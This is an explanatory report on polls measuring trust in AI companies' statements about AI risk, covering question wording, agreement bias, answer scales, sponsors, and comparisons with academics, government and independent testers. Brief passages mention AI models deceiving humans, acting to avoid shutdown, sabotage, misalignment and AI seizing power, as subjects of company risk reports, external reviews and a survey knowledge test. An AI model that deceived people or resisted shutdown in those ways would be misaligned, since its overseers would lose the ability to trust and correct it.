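# How Far the Public, Officials and Experts Trust What AI Companies Say About AI Risk

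## What it means to trust an AI company about risk

AI companies are the firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. They also supply much of what others know about the dangers of those models. Their executives write essays and testify to legislators, and their staff test models before release and publish some of the results. A risk statement is anything a company says in public about how dangerous its AI is, from an offhand remark to a table of test scores. Source trust is the willingness to believe what a speaker says on a subject. Researchers have tried to measure how much citizens, officials and experts trust AI companies in this sense, mostly by asking them, and the answers depend heavily on what the researchers asked about.

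Trust matters because AI companies know things that outsiders do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review for policymakers, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outside scientists cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the secrecy is reasonable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that details of how a company uses and guards its own models could help competitors, or help an attacker get around the safeguards.

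The companies also have money at stake. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and many of the possible harms would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. This is a reason to doubt any given statement, but it doesn't prove that the statement is misleading.

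### Four objects of trust

Someone who says "I don't trust AI companies" may doubt what the companies say about danger, and only this kind of doubt concerns source trust. The person could also doubt what AI systems output, perhaps because a chatbot once gave them an invented court case. They could doubt how the companies behave, for instance whether a company looks after personal data or holds back a product that is not ready. Or they could distrust a particular chief executive.

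A person can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. A programmer can rely on a model's code every day and regard the developer's safety reports as marketing. A voter may believe all of a company's warnings and still think the company reckless, perhaps partly because of those warnings.

Surveys tend not to distinguish among the four. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI, and to manage it in the best interests of the public. Both questions concern conduct, so the finding that 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI doesn't show whether they believed what those companies said about risk. "Tech companies" is also a much wider group than AI companies.

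Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that trust is hard to measure because it is a construct, an abstract idea that social scientists can study only through particular questions. One pollster may ask about reliability, while another asks about integrity or competence. Pollsters have seldom asked people directly whether they believe what AI companies say about danger. Most of the available figures therefore measure something related to this source trust, and anyone who uses them has to justify the inference from one to the other.

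### Competence, honesty and concern for the listener

Few people can check a claim about what an AI model might do. The literature review *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* describes an alternative, which is to ask whom to believe rather than what is true. People look for signs that a speaker is ignorant or deceptive and adjust their trust accordingly.

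Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, worked out what laypeople look for when deciding whether to trust an expert. The researchers had people rate the author of a science blog on pairs of opposite words, such as competent and incompetent or honest and dishonest. The ratings fell into three clusters, which they named expertise, integrity and benevolence. A listener judges whether the speaker knows the subject, is honest about it, and cares what happens to other people.

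In another experiment, 137 people, mostly young and well educated, read a short post about neurology and rated six possible authors on a seven-point scale. One was a neurologist accused of releasing a drug for his company, mainly for profit, without properly studying its side effects. The table compares his average scores with those of two other authors. Higher scores mean more trust.

| Author, as described to the raters | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
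|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist accused of putting profit first | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
| Neurologist whose goal is to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |
| Medical student after three semesters | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |

The profit-minded neurologist still scored above the middle of the scale on expertise. He scored a little over one point lower on expertise than the neurologist who wanted to help patients, but more than three points lower on integrity and four on benevolence. Raters thought the student knew less than either neurologist, but they did not think he was dishonest.

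An AI company is in a position somewhat like the first neurologist's. A listener can accept that its engineers know more about their model than anyone else and still expect the company to slant what it tells the public because it sells the model. The parallel is loose, since the raters were judging one man whom others had accused of wrongdoing, and a company with a profit motive but no scandal might lose less trust. But it does show why publishing more technical detail may do little for a company's credibility, because detail mostly addresses doubts about competence.

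*Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* argues that trusting someone's expertise involves trusting them to be competent, to admit what they do not know, and to put professional duty first when interests conflict. When a survey question uses only the word "trust", each respondent has to decide how much weight to give each of these.

### Warnings and reassurances

AI companies make two kinds of statements about risk: warnings that AI is or may become dangerous, and reassurances that a system is safe or its risk is low. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has issued both.

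In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay about the dangers of powerful AI. Semafor reported that he thought disaster plausible but not inevitable, and that the possibilities included AI seizing power and individuals using it to make biological weapons. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his line that we are "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Three months earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had reached a much calmer conclusion about the models the company then had in use. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" that they would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August and public only in redacted form, argues for low risk at far greater length, with numbered claims and a list of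 ways the argument could fail.

The essay and the reports don't contradict each other, because the essay was about where the technology is heading and the reports were about particular models at a particular time. But together they make trust harder to measure. Someone who disbelieves the essay thinks AI is less dangerous than Amodei does, and perhaps suspects hype, while someone who disbelieves the reports thinks the models are more dangerous than Anthropic admits. Both would say no if asked whether they trust what Anthropic says about AI risk. There is also no reason to expect people to believe the two kinds of statement equally, since a warning can look like an admission against the company's own interest.

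### Other voices on AI risk

A level of trust is hard to judge without a comparison. Half the public believing the companies would be a good result if no other source did better, but not if nine in ten people believed university scientists. Researchers therefore also ask how much people trust what other bodies, or comparison sources, say about AI risk. Zhang and Dafoe's list, which they drew up for their questions about conduct, included university researchers, the US military, intelligence agencies, the federal government and the United Nations.

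Independent testers are a newer addition. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a trial assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. Such a tester has some of the company's inside knowledge but does not sell the product.

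METR was fairly open about the limits of its independence. Any company could have dropped out without the public being told, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR also needs good working relations with the firms it assesses, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they judge is not yet feasible. Survey respondents who strongly trust "independent testers" may be imagining audits closer to that level than to anything METR could do in 2026.

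### How a poll works

A poll puts the same questions to a sample of people to learn about a much larger group. Keeter explains in *Polling course overview*, an introduction for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, that a poll's accuracy depends most on how the pollster finds the sample. In a random sample, everybody in the population has a known chance of selection. The pollster might draw home addresses at random and post an invitation to each. About 1,000 people chosen this way can represent some 260 million American adults.

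Many people invited to take polls refuse, and some groups, such as non-graduates, refuse more often than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose non-graduates make up 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample. Each non-graduate's answer then counts as 1.2 answers and each graduate's as 0.8. This works only for traits whose true share the pollster knows, usually from a census. No census records how many people distrust institutions. If those people refuse more often, polls will overstate trust, and weighting by age or education may not correct the error.

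Opt-in polls do not sample people at random. People sign up online, often for small rewards, and the pollster weights or selects them to resemble the population. These polls are cheap, but they attract people who click through the questions for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 people in an opt-in survey. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% fell for at least one of four traps. Bogus respondents often answer yes regardless of the question, so a yes-or-no question about believing AI companies would count many of them as believers. They also tend to claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, which can produce false differences between groups. AI makes such fraud easier to commit at scale, according to the Pew Research Center. Mercer found that screening helps but does not reliably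 solve the problem, and considers panels recruited offline by random sampling generally immune to it.

Even a perfect random sample can by chance contain too many trusting people or too few. The margin of error expresses this. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American association of pollsters, takes the case of a poll that finds 58% approval with a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points. The true figure then probably lies between 55% and 61%. "Probably" usually means 95% confidence: if pollsters repeated the exercise many times, about 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the margin is

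1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points when half of them give a particular answer, which is where the margin is widest. For a subgroup of 200 within the same poll, the margin is 6.9 points, so a claim about one party or age group is less precise than the headline figure. Weighting widens the margin further. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance of an estimate. The margin grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 raises a margin of 3.1 points to 3.8.

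The margin of error calculation does not apply to opt-in polls, because nobody knows what chance each volunteer had of being in the sample. Pollsters sometimes publish a "credibility interval" for these polls, which looks the same but rests on assumptions that are hard to check. A margin of error also does not account for a badly worded question. If a poll asks about companies' conduct and a newspaper reports the answers as belief in what they say about risk, a larger sample would not correct the mistake.

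### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a listener's attitude toward a speaker, and it is what polls measure. Whether the speaker is trustworthy depends on how much they know and how honestly they report it. The number of people who believe a company's reassurance doesn't change whether it is true, or reduce the danger if it is false. Finding out whether it is true requires someone who can examine the evidence.

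METR has done this for parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI systems that speed up AI research itself, and draws on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If METR is right, members of the public who disbelieved Anthropic's low-risk conclusion on this subject were mistaken, even if they had good reasons to doubt the company. A slightly earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go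 on, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They described their review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms for future ones.

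## How question wording changes the level of trust found

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of the public that trusts AI companies ranges from about a quarter to a half. Opinion may have changed over that period, but the pollsters also asked about different things, and none of their headline questions was about whether people believe what the companies say about risk.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported one of the low figures. Only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

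The high figure is a year older and comes from Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, surveyed 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025, with a stated margin of error of 2.17 points. It asked how much they trusted various bodies "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". 20% said they had a lot of trust in "technology companies that are developing AI", and 30% said they had some.

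A third pollster, Morning Consult, asks Americans whether they trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averaged the answers for nine brands in March and April 2026.

| Poll | What people said they trusted or distrusted | Trust | Distrust | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% | 74% | 2% |
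| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Technology companies developing AI, to ensure proper guardrails | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Laughlin, March–April 2026 | AI brands, to do the right thing (average) | 25% | 17% | 58% |

Quinnipiac and Morning Consult found almost the same level of trust, but distrust was more than four times as high in Quinnipiac's poll. A newspaper could accurately report either that only a quarter of people trust AI companies or that more people trust AI brands than distrust them.

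### Whom and what the question is about

Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, who are rich, famous and often in the news, rather than about the companies themselves. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a one-question poll from 13 November, also asked about the leaders of major AI companies. The words "in general" in its question encourage people to judge the leaders' whole character, so a respondent might be thinking of layoffs, politics or a lawsuit.

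Fathom asked about ensuring guardrails, which is closer to risk but still concerns what companies do rather than what they say. People could also say yes because they think only the companies know how to ensure them. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses using AI responsibly, which includes banks with chatbots as well as companies like OpenAI, and found that 27% had some or a lot of trust.

Even a small change in what a question calls the companies can affect the level of trust found. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026, the share who trusted "AI companies" to use AI responsibly was 14 points lower than the share who did not. For "large tech companies", the gap was 18 points.

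That survey also came closest to asking about risk statements. According to Laughlin, 13% of adults agreed that US AI companies "are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products". A third agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", and 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. At least 54% agreed with neither statement about risk, so the 87% who did not agree that the companies are upfront cannot all be counted as thinking the companies hide the risks. The statement about downplaying is also loaded, because agreeing with it means accepting that the concerns are legitimate.

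Quinnipiac's poll also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Some 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Several of the leaders have themselves warned of catastrophe, so combining this 73% with the 74% who have little or no trust in the leaders does not show that the public rejects what companies say about risk. Many Americans seem to agree with people they do not trust on that subject, perhaps because they heard the same warning from somebody else.

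### Answer scales

Pollsters usually offer four levels of trust and then combine them in pairs. Where they divide the levels is partly a matter of judgment. Quinnipiac counted the 29% who had "not so much" trust as people without trust, and Claims Journal reported that 74% "didn't trust" the leaders. It would be equally fair to say that 53% had at least a little trust.

Laughlin's report has a starker example, on trust in AI itself. In May 2026, 15% of adults trusted AI a lot, 22% some, 27% a little and 36% not at all. The report's heading for this result, that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, counts "trust a little" as distrust. Counting that answer as trust would instead mean that nearly two-thirds trust AI.

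Quinnipiac and Fathom used almost identical answer scales, both running from "a lot" through "some" to two levels of distrust, so the scale doesn't explain the 26-point gap between them. People who chose "a lot" account for 17 of those points, and it seems unlikely that mentioning guardrails alone would raise the share choosing "a lot" six- or sevenfold.

The two samples may simply have differed. Fathom's respondents were unusually positive about AI, with 36% saying they were excited about it and 33% concerned. Roser gathered five American surveys from 2026 that recruited people by random sampling, and each found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Fathom's note on methods does not explain how it recruited its 2025 respondents, so its 50% figure is weak evidence that half the public trusted the companies, even on guardrails. Trust may also have fallen between the two polls, but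 their results can't show how much of the gap came from each cause.

### Middle answers and "don't know"

When a question offers a middle answer, many people take it. In the Pew Research Center survey that Roser uses, 37% chose the middle option between excitement and concern about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result from a random-sample panel of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July. Asked what AI would do to the United States over ten years, 18% expected a positive impact, 39% a negative one and 35% an equal mixture, while 8% were not sure. Counting only those who answered positive or negative would raise the positive share from 18% to 32%.

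YouGov often includes a midpoint when it asks about trustworthiness. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (February 2026), 30% of Americans rated the Bureau of Labor Statistics as trustworthy, 21% rated it as untrustworthy, a third said neither, and 17% did not know. With a midpoint, trust and distrust can both be low, so a reader needs to see both figures.

A midpoint such as "neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy" suits a person who has weighed a company up and is lukewarm about it, while a no-opinion option such as "don't know" suits someone who has never heard of it. If a survey has only one of these options, both people have to use it, and if it has neither, they must guess or refuse to answer.

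The no-opinion option probably accounts for much of the difference between Quinnipiac's and Morning Consult's results. Morning Consult lists "Don't know / No opinion" among the answers, and 73% chose it for Anthropic. Only 17% of Americans trusted Anthropic, but even fewer, 9%, distrusted it. For the better-known OpenAI, 32% trusted the brand, 23% distrusted it and 44% had no opinion.

A CNBC and Generation Lab poll from August 2026 asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine named technology bosses to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that at least 65% distrusted each of them, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him. These two figures add up to 100%, so they include no one without an opinion, although some respondents probably had no settled view of Nadella.

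The way people take the survey also matters. A telephone interviewer may accept "don't know" without offering it, while a web page has to display the option or let people skip the question. A Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire about AI has a "don't know" code for telephone interviews but not for the web version, and Pew combines these answers with refusals and skipped questions for analysis. Comparing two polls should therefore start with what respondents saw or heard.

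### Agreement bias

Surveys that read out a statement and ask whether people agree tend to overstate agreement, because some respondents agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. They may be trying to be polite, be in a hurry, or assume the pollster knows best. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with every statement, and a share *t* of everyone else trusts the companies. If the statement is "AI companies can be trusted", the measured level of trust is

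a + (1 − a)t.

If the statement is "AI companies cannot be trusted", only people who disagree count as trusting, and the measured level is

(1 − a)t.

The two results differ by *a*. If *t* is 30% and *a* is 15%, the first statement gives 40.5% trust and the second gives 25.5%, from the same public. A pollster can estimate the bias by giving each version to a random half of the sample and comparing the results.

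The best-known early figure on trust in AI executives comes from a question that counted anyone who agreed out of habit as distrusting. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 American voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The press release paraphrases the question, but a later AIPI poll, apparently from May 2024, prints a version of it in full: "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". Of 1,053 respondents, 73% agreed, 14% disagreed and 12% were not sure.

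Three days after the 2023 AIPI poll ended, more people also agreed than disagreed with a statement pointing the other way. In Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), 48% of 1,000 adults agreed that they trusted tech companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly, and 42% disagreed. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 30% would have had to agree with both statements. The results suggest agreement bias but don't establish it, because different people answered each poll, and someone can trust companies to keep a particular promise without wanting them to regulate themselves.

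Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) suggests that agreement bias was not the main source of the 82%. It reported that 83% of 1,023 adults surveyed through a random-sample panel in June 2023 did not trust the companies to develop AI responsibly, and 15% did. The 48% from July therefore looks like an outlier. Between the two Ipsos polls, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, and the July poll was largely about those commitments. It also used an opt-in sample. Any of these could have raised the figure.

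News coverage again changed how the AIPI result was described. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) ran it under the headline that Americans "distrust AI giants". Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported that 82% distrusted executives "to make wise decisions with their own creation". The original question was about how to regulate the industry, and a voter who thinks the executives wise and honest can still say that no industry should write its own rules. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people believed the executives.

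### An index of three questions

Some researchers ask several questions and average the answers. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, did this with data from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that surveyed 1,099 American adults online between May and July 2023. Their index of trust in the AI industry has three parts:

- how far people trust companies, as one of the "parts" of AI systems, on a sliding scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much);
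- whether they trust the creators of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to "put safety over profits";
- whether they trust that the creators of an AI "can control all current and future versions" of it.

For the last two questions, "no" scored 1, "not sure" 4 and "yes" 7. The average over all three questions was 3.34, a little below the midpoint of 4.

People answer any single question somewhat erratically, and averaging their answers to several questions cancels out part of the error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people four of its AI questions twice, about four months apart, and the correlations between their first and second answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some of those people had changed their minds, but others had probably just answered inconsistently. Answers to the three trust questions also move together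 fairly closely. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.76, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or more.

But the questions measure different things. Putting safety over profits is a matter of integrity and concern for others, whereas controlling every future version is a matter of competence. Three people who put the slider at 4 could therefore get the same score while holding different views. One thinks the creators can control their systems but care only about money, and scores (4 + 1 + 7)/3 = 4. Another is unsure about everything else, and the third thinks the creators mean well but can't control their systems. They also score 4. The three would probably react very differently to a company's safety report.

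The average for a single question also hides how the answers were distributed. The safety-over-profits question had a mean of 3.19, which is consistent with anywhere from none to more than a third of respondents saying yes. Bullock and colleagues also report a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, of 2.40. Only one split of the three possible answers fits both numbers: about 49% no, 29% not sure and 22% yes. The 22% is close to Quinnipiac's 24%, although Quinnipiac asked a different question.

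The control question cannot be broken down this way because the paper gives its mean as 4.84, identical to the figure for a question about governments, which is probably a copying error. The index average of 3.34 implies that the control question's mean is about 3.4.

The index is reasonable for relating trust to policy views, which was Bullock and colleagues' purpose. They found that people with more trust in the industry were less likely to support slowing AI development. The index is less suitable for estimating how many people trust AI companies, because no score on it separates those who trust them from those who don't.

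### Preambles, order and sponsors

Many questions start with a sentence of background, which can itself influence the answers. Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023), a poll by a group that campaigns against the power of large technology firms, asked 1,208 registered voters who should lead on AI policy. The answer that favoured Congress included the argument that Congress represents the public interest and that regulation would otherwise be "driven solely by the profit motives" of technology companies. Some 41% chose it, but the poll cannot separate those who wanted Congress in charge from those who were only reacting to the mention of profit motives.

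Earlier questions can also act as a preamble. In AIPI's later poll, the item on executives came right after one that asked people whether they agreed with "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence". People who have just agreed with that may be more inclined to distrust those who build AI. The available answers matter too. In the same poll, half the respondents agreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, with 17% not sure. A few questions later, 83% said progress should be "going slower", when the only alternative was "going faster". The second question asks for a milder change, which explains part of the jump, but it also had no answer for people who were content with the current pace.

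The order of the answers has a smaller effect. People reading a list tend to favour the options near the top, and people listening to one tend to remember the end. Pew Research Center therefore reverses the order of substantive answers for some respondents and records which order each person got. This keeps the habit of picking the first answer from favouring one side, though it doesn't stop the habit itself.

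Sponsors can usually get a helpful result without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and write the summary. AIPI said it wanted to use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Fathom's summary contrasts 50% trust in tech companies with 35% trust in "the federal government" to govern AI, but the body of the report shows that the 35% is for elected officials in Washington. Federal agencies, which appear in the same table as the companies, got 42%, so the gap was 8 points rather than 15. Fathom favours giving independent experts a larger role, and it described them to respondents as "including those from groups representing the public interest", but gave no similarly favourable description of the companies.

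Commercial pollsters also have interests. Morning Consult sells brand tracking, and it warns in its report that consumer distrust is a growing threat to the AI industry. Such interests don't make the numbers wrong, but readers should look up the question before using the percentage. An advocacy group's poll with a neutral question and a full table of answers is more useful than a university's poll known only from a headline.

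### A question about belief in risk statements

A question that measures source trust on AI risk, and avoids most of these problems, might run as follows:

> OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some other companies develop advanced AI systems. Suppose one of these companies said publicly that the risk of its newest AI system causing serious harm was low. Would you believe that statement, or not believe it?
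>
> Definitely believe it
> Probably believe it
> Probably not believe it
> Definitely not believe it
> Don't know enough to say

The opening sentence names the companies, without giving an opinion of them, so that people don't answer about social media or online shopping. The drawback of naming firms is that some people will think of Google's search engine. A pollster could check for this by leaving the names out for part of the sample. The phrase "one of these companies" keeps the focus off individual executives.

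"Said publicly" makes the question about a statement, and "its newest AI system" ties that statement to something the company knows better than outsiders do. "Serious harm" rules out trivial errors but is still vague, so a pollster interested in catastrophes would need more specific wording, such as "many deaths".

A random half of the sample should get the word "high" instead of "low". The "low" version measures belief in a reassurance and the "high" version measures belief in a warning. The pollster should report the two results separately, since an average would hide the difference. In a poll with Quinnipiac's size and margin of error, each half would contain about 600 people, and the results would need to differ by about 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

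The wording "believe that statement, or not believe it" mentions both sides, so it doesn't steer people who tend to agree toward either answer. Each side has two answers, and half the respondents should get them in reverse order. The list has no midpoint because many undecided people would choose it. This leaves people who half believe the company without an exact match, but they can still choose "probably". "Don't know enough to say" should stay last, visible on screen and read aloud in telephone interviews, and pollsters should include the people who choose it in the total when calculating percentages. The question should come near the start of the survey, before anything about job losses or human extinction.

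Wording alone can't separate trust in a company from existing beliefs about AI. People already convinced that AI is dangerous would reject a statement that the risk is low, even from a speaker they trust completely. Testing both a reassurance and a warning helps a little. If few people believe either statement, they probably distrust the companies. If many believe the warning and few the reassurance, they may be judging the claim by what they already think of AI, or they may find a company more believable when it says something against its own interest. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to attribute the same statements to a speaker with no commercial interest in AI.

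## Comparing companies with academics, governments and independent testers

In polls, Americans usually trust AI companies less than academics or independent experts. Whether they trust the companies more or less than the government has varied with the year, the question's wording and the answer options. Most of these questions are about who should test AI or make decisions about it. The one closest to trust in what companies say about risk is about whom people trust for guidance on AI safety.

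### Guidance on AI safety

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the survey that included this question. The institute (FLI) is a think tank that wants strict limits on advanced AI. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). AI researchers at universities were the most trusted source, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five adults said they trusted nobody.

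People follow guidance only if they believe the person giving it, so this is fairly close to trust in the source. But "guidance on AI safety" could also mean practical advice, such as whether to let a child use a chatbot. Someone could want that advice from a professor without having any view on whether OpenAI exaggerates the risk of catastrophe.

FLI reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most, and that the companies and their leaders scored "significantly lower". The 69% apparently includes everyone who chose at least one of three sources: university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies. Comparing it with the companies' score is unfair, because a combined figure for three sources will nearly always be higher than the figure for one. The 69% does show that few people trusted the companies alone. Another one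 in five trusted nobody, so only about one adult in ten could have trusted company staff while choosing none of the three.

Bryson Gillette's survey also scored people on their knowledge of what AI can already do, using 16 items. The lowest-scoring 15% trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. The highest-scoring 24% favoured university researchers, though 26% of this group would trust no one.

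There are three reasons to be cautious about concluding that people trust AI companies until they learn more about AI. The low-scoring group contained only about 300 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points even before weighting. Careless respondents would also produce this pattern, because people who click at random will do badly on the test and choose company staff about as often as academics. Finally, two of the test items were about whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. People who have heard and believed warnings about AI are more likely to get those right, so the score partly measures belief in AI risk.

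By contrast, self-described experts, frequent users and technology workers were more open than average to company involvement in how AI develops. Among people who said they knew nothing about AI, 31% trusted nobody on safety.

### Testing AI and making decisions about it

Gallup asked a different question in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technological competition. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. People could choose more than one.

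The 37% figure doesn't measure how many people would believe a company's test results. People can want carmakers to crash-test their own cars, if only because carmakers should pay for the tests, and still prefer independent safety ratings. Answers about who should write the rules varied even more with the arrangement proposed. Only 16% wanted each company to set its own rules, but 53% wanted companies to write a shared set together, about as many as wanted the government to write them (54%). Many Americans seem to accept a role for the industry as long as no firm judges itself. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which summarises a follow-up survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, covers the use of AI and trust in the technology but not who should test it.

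Anthropic's Public Record is by far the largest of these surveys. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

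Anthropic reports a national margin of error of 0.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 0.4 points, so the design effect is roughly 2. This is probably in large part because the survey oversampled small states and then weighted those responses down. The precision matters less than it seems, since a large sample doesn't correct for who joins an online panel.

When Anthropic published this unflattering number about its industry, it also mentioned its earlier proposals for mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous releases. The finding helps Anthropic's case for both. It is also about decisions rather than whether people believe what the companies say.

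### The 2018 baseline

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 people from 6 to 14 June 2018, before chatbots became widespread (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). Each respondent saw five organisations or groups, drawn at random from a longer list, and said how much confidence they had in each to develop AI in the public's best interests. Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military, 44% in tech companies and 30% in the civilian government. The full results are in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

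Because of the random draw, only about 670 people rated university researchers and a similar number rated tech companies. Chance alone could produce about a 5-point gap between two groups of that size, and weighting adds to the uncertainty. The academics' 6-point lead was therefore barely distinguishable from a tie, but the companies' lead over the government was clear.

| Survey | Question | Companies | Government | Academics or independent experts |
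|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI, 2018 | Confidence to develop AI in the public's best interests | 44% (tech companies) | 30% (civilian) | 50% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | 37% (each company) | 48% | 72% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% (AI companies) | 20% (federal) | 43% |

The 44% and 15% figures come from different questions, so the 29-point gap can't be read as a measured decline. In 2018, "tech companies" brought to mind phones and online shopping, and it is easier to have confidence in a firm to develop a product than to trust it to make decisions for society. The order of the sources may be a better guide than the levels, since each pollster asked the same question about every source. On that measure, academics and experts now rank well above the companies.

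It is less clear how the companies compare with the government. They were far ahead in 2018 and slightly behind in Anthropic's survey. But in Fathom's poll, taken only two or three months before Anthropic's, technology companies were 8 points ahead of federal agencies on ensuring proper guardrails. People may think that companies are better able to build safeguards but that the government has more right to make decisions, which would make the two later results consistent.

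### Rating, ranking and picking

Pollsters can compare sources by asking people to rate each one separately, rank them all, pick one, or pick as many as they like. The choice of method can reverse the result even if nobody's opinion changes.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 trust university researchers a great deal and AI companies a little. Another 20 trust only the government, 10 trust only the companies, and 20 trust nobody.

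| Format | Researchers | Companies | Government | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: share with at least a little trust | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Picking one | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

AI companies rank first when people rate each source separately, but last when people pick the one source they would go to before any other. Both results are accurate, because people can give a company's statement some credit and still turn to someone else first.

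When people can pick several sources, they tend to tick fewer than they would say they trust if asked about each one separately, though in principle the two formats should give the same result. Asking for the "most trusted" sources, as FLI did, makes the question more like one that allows a single choice. Ranking shows the order of sources but not how much people trust any of them. The twenty who trust nobody would still have to put somebody first, and a person who ranks the companies last out of five might trust all five.

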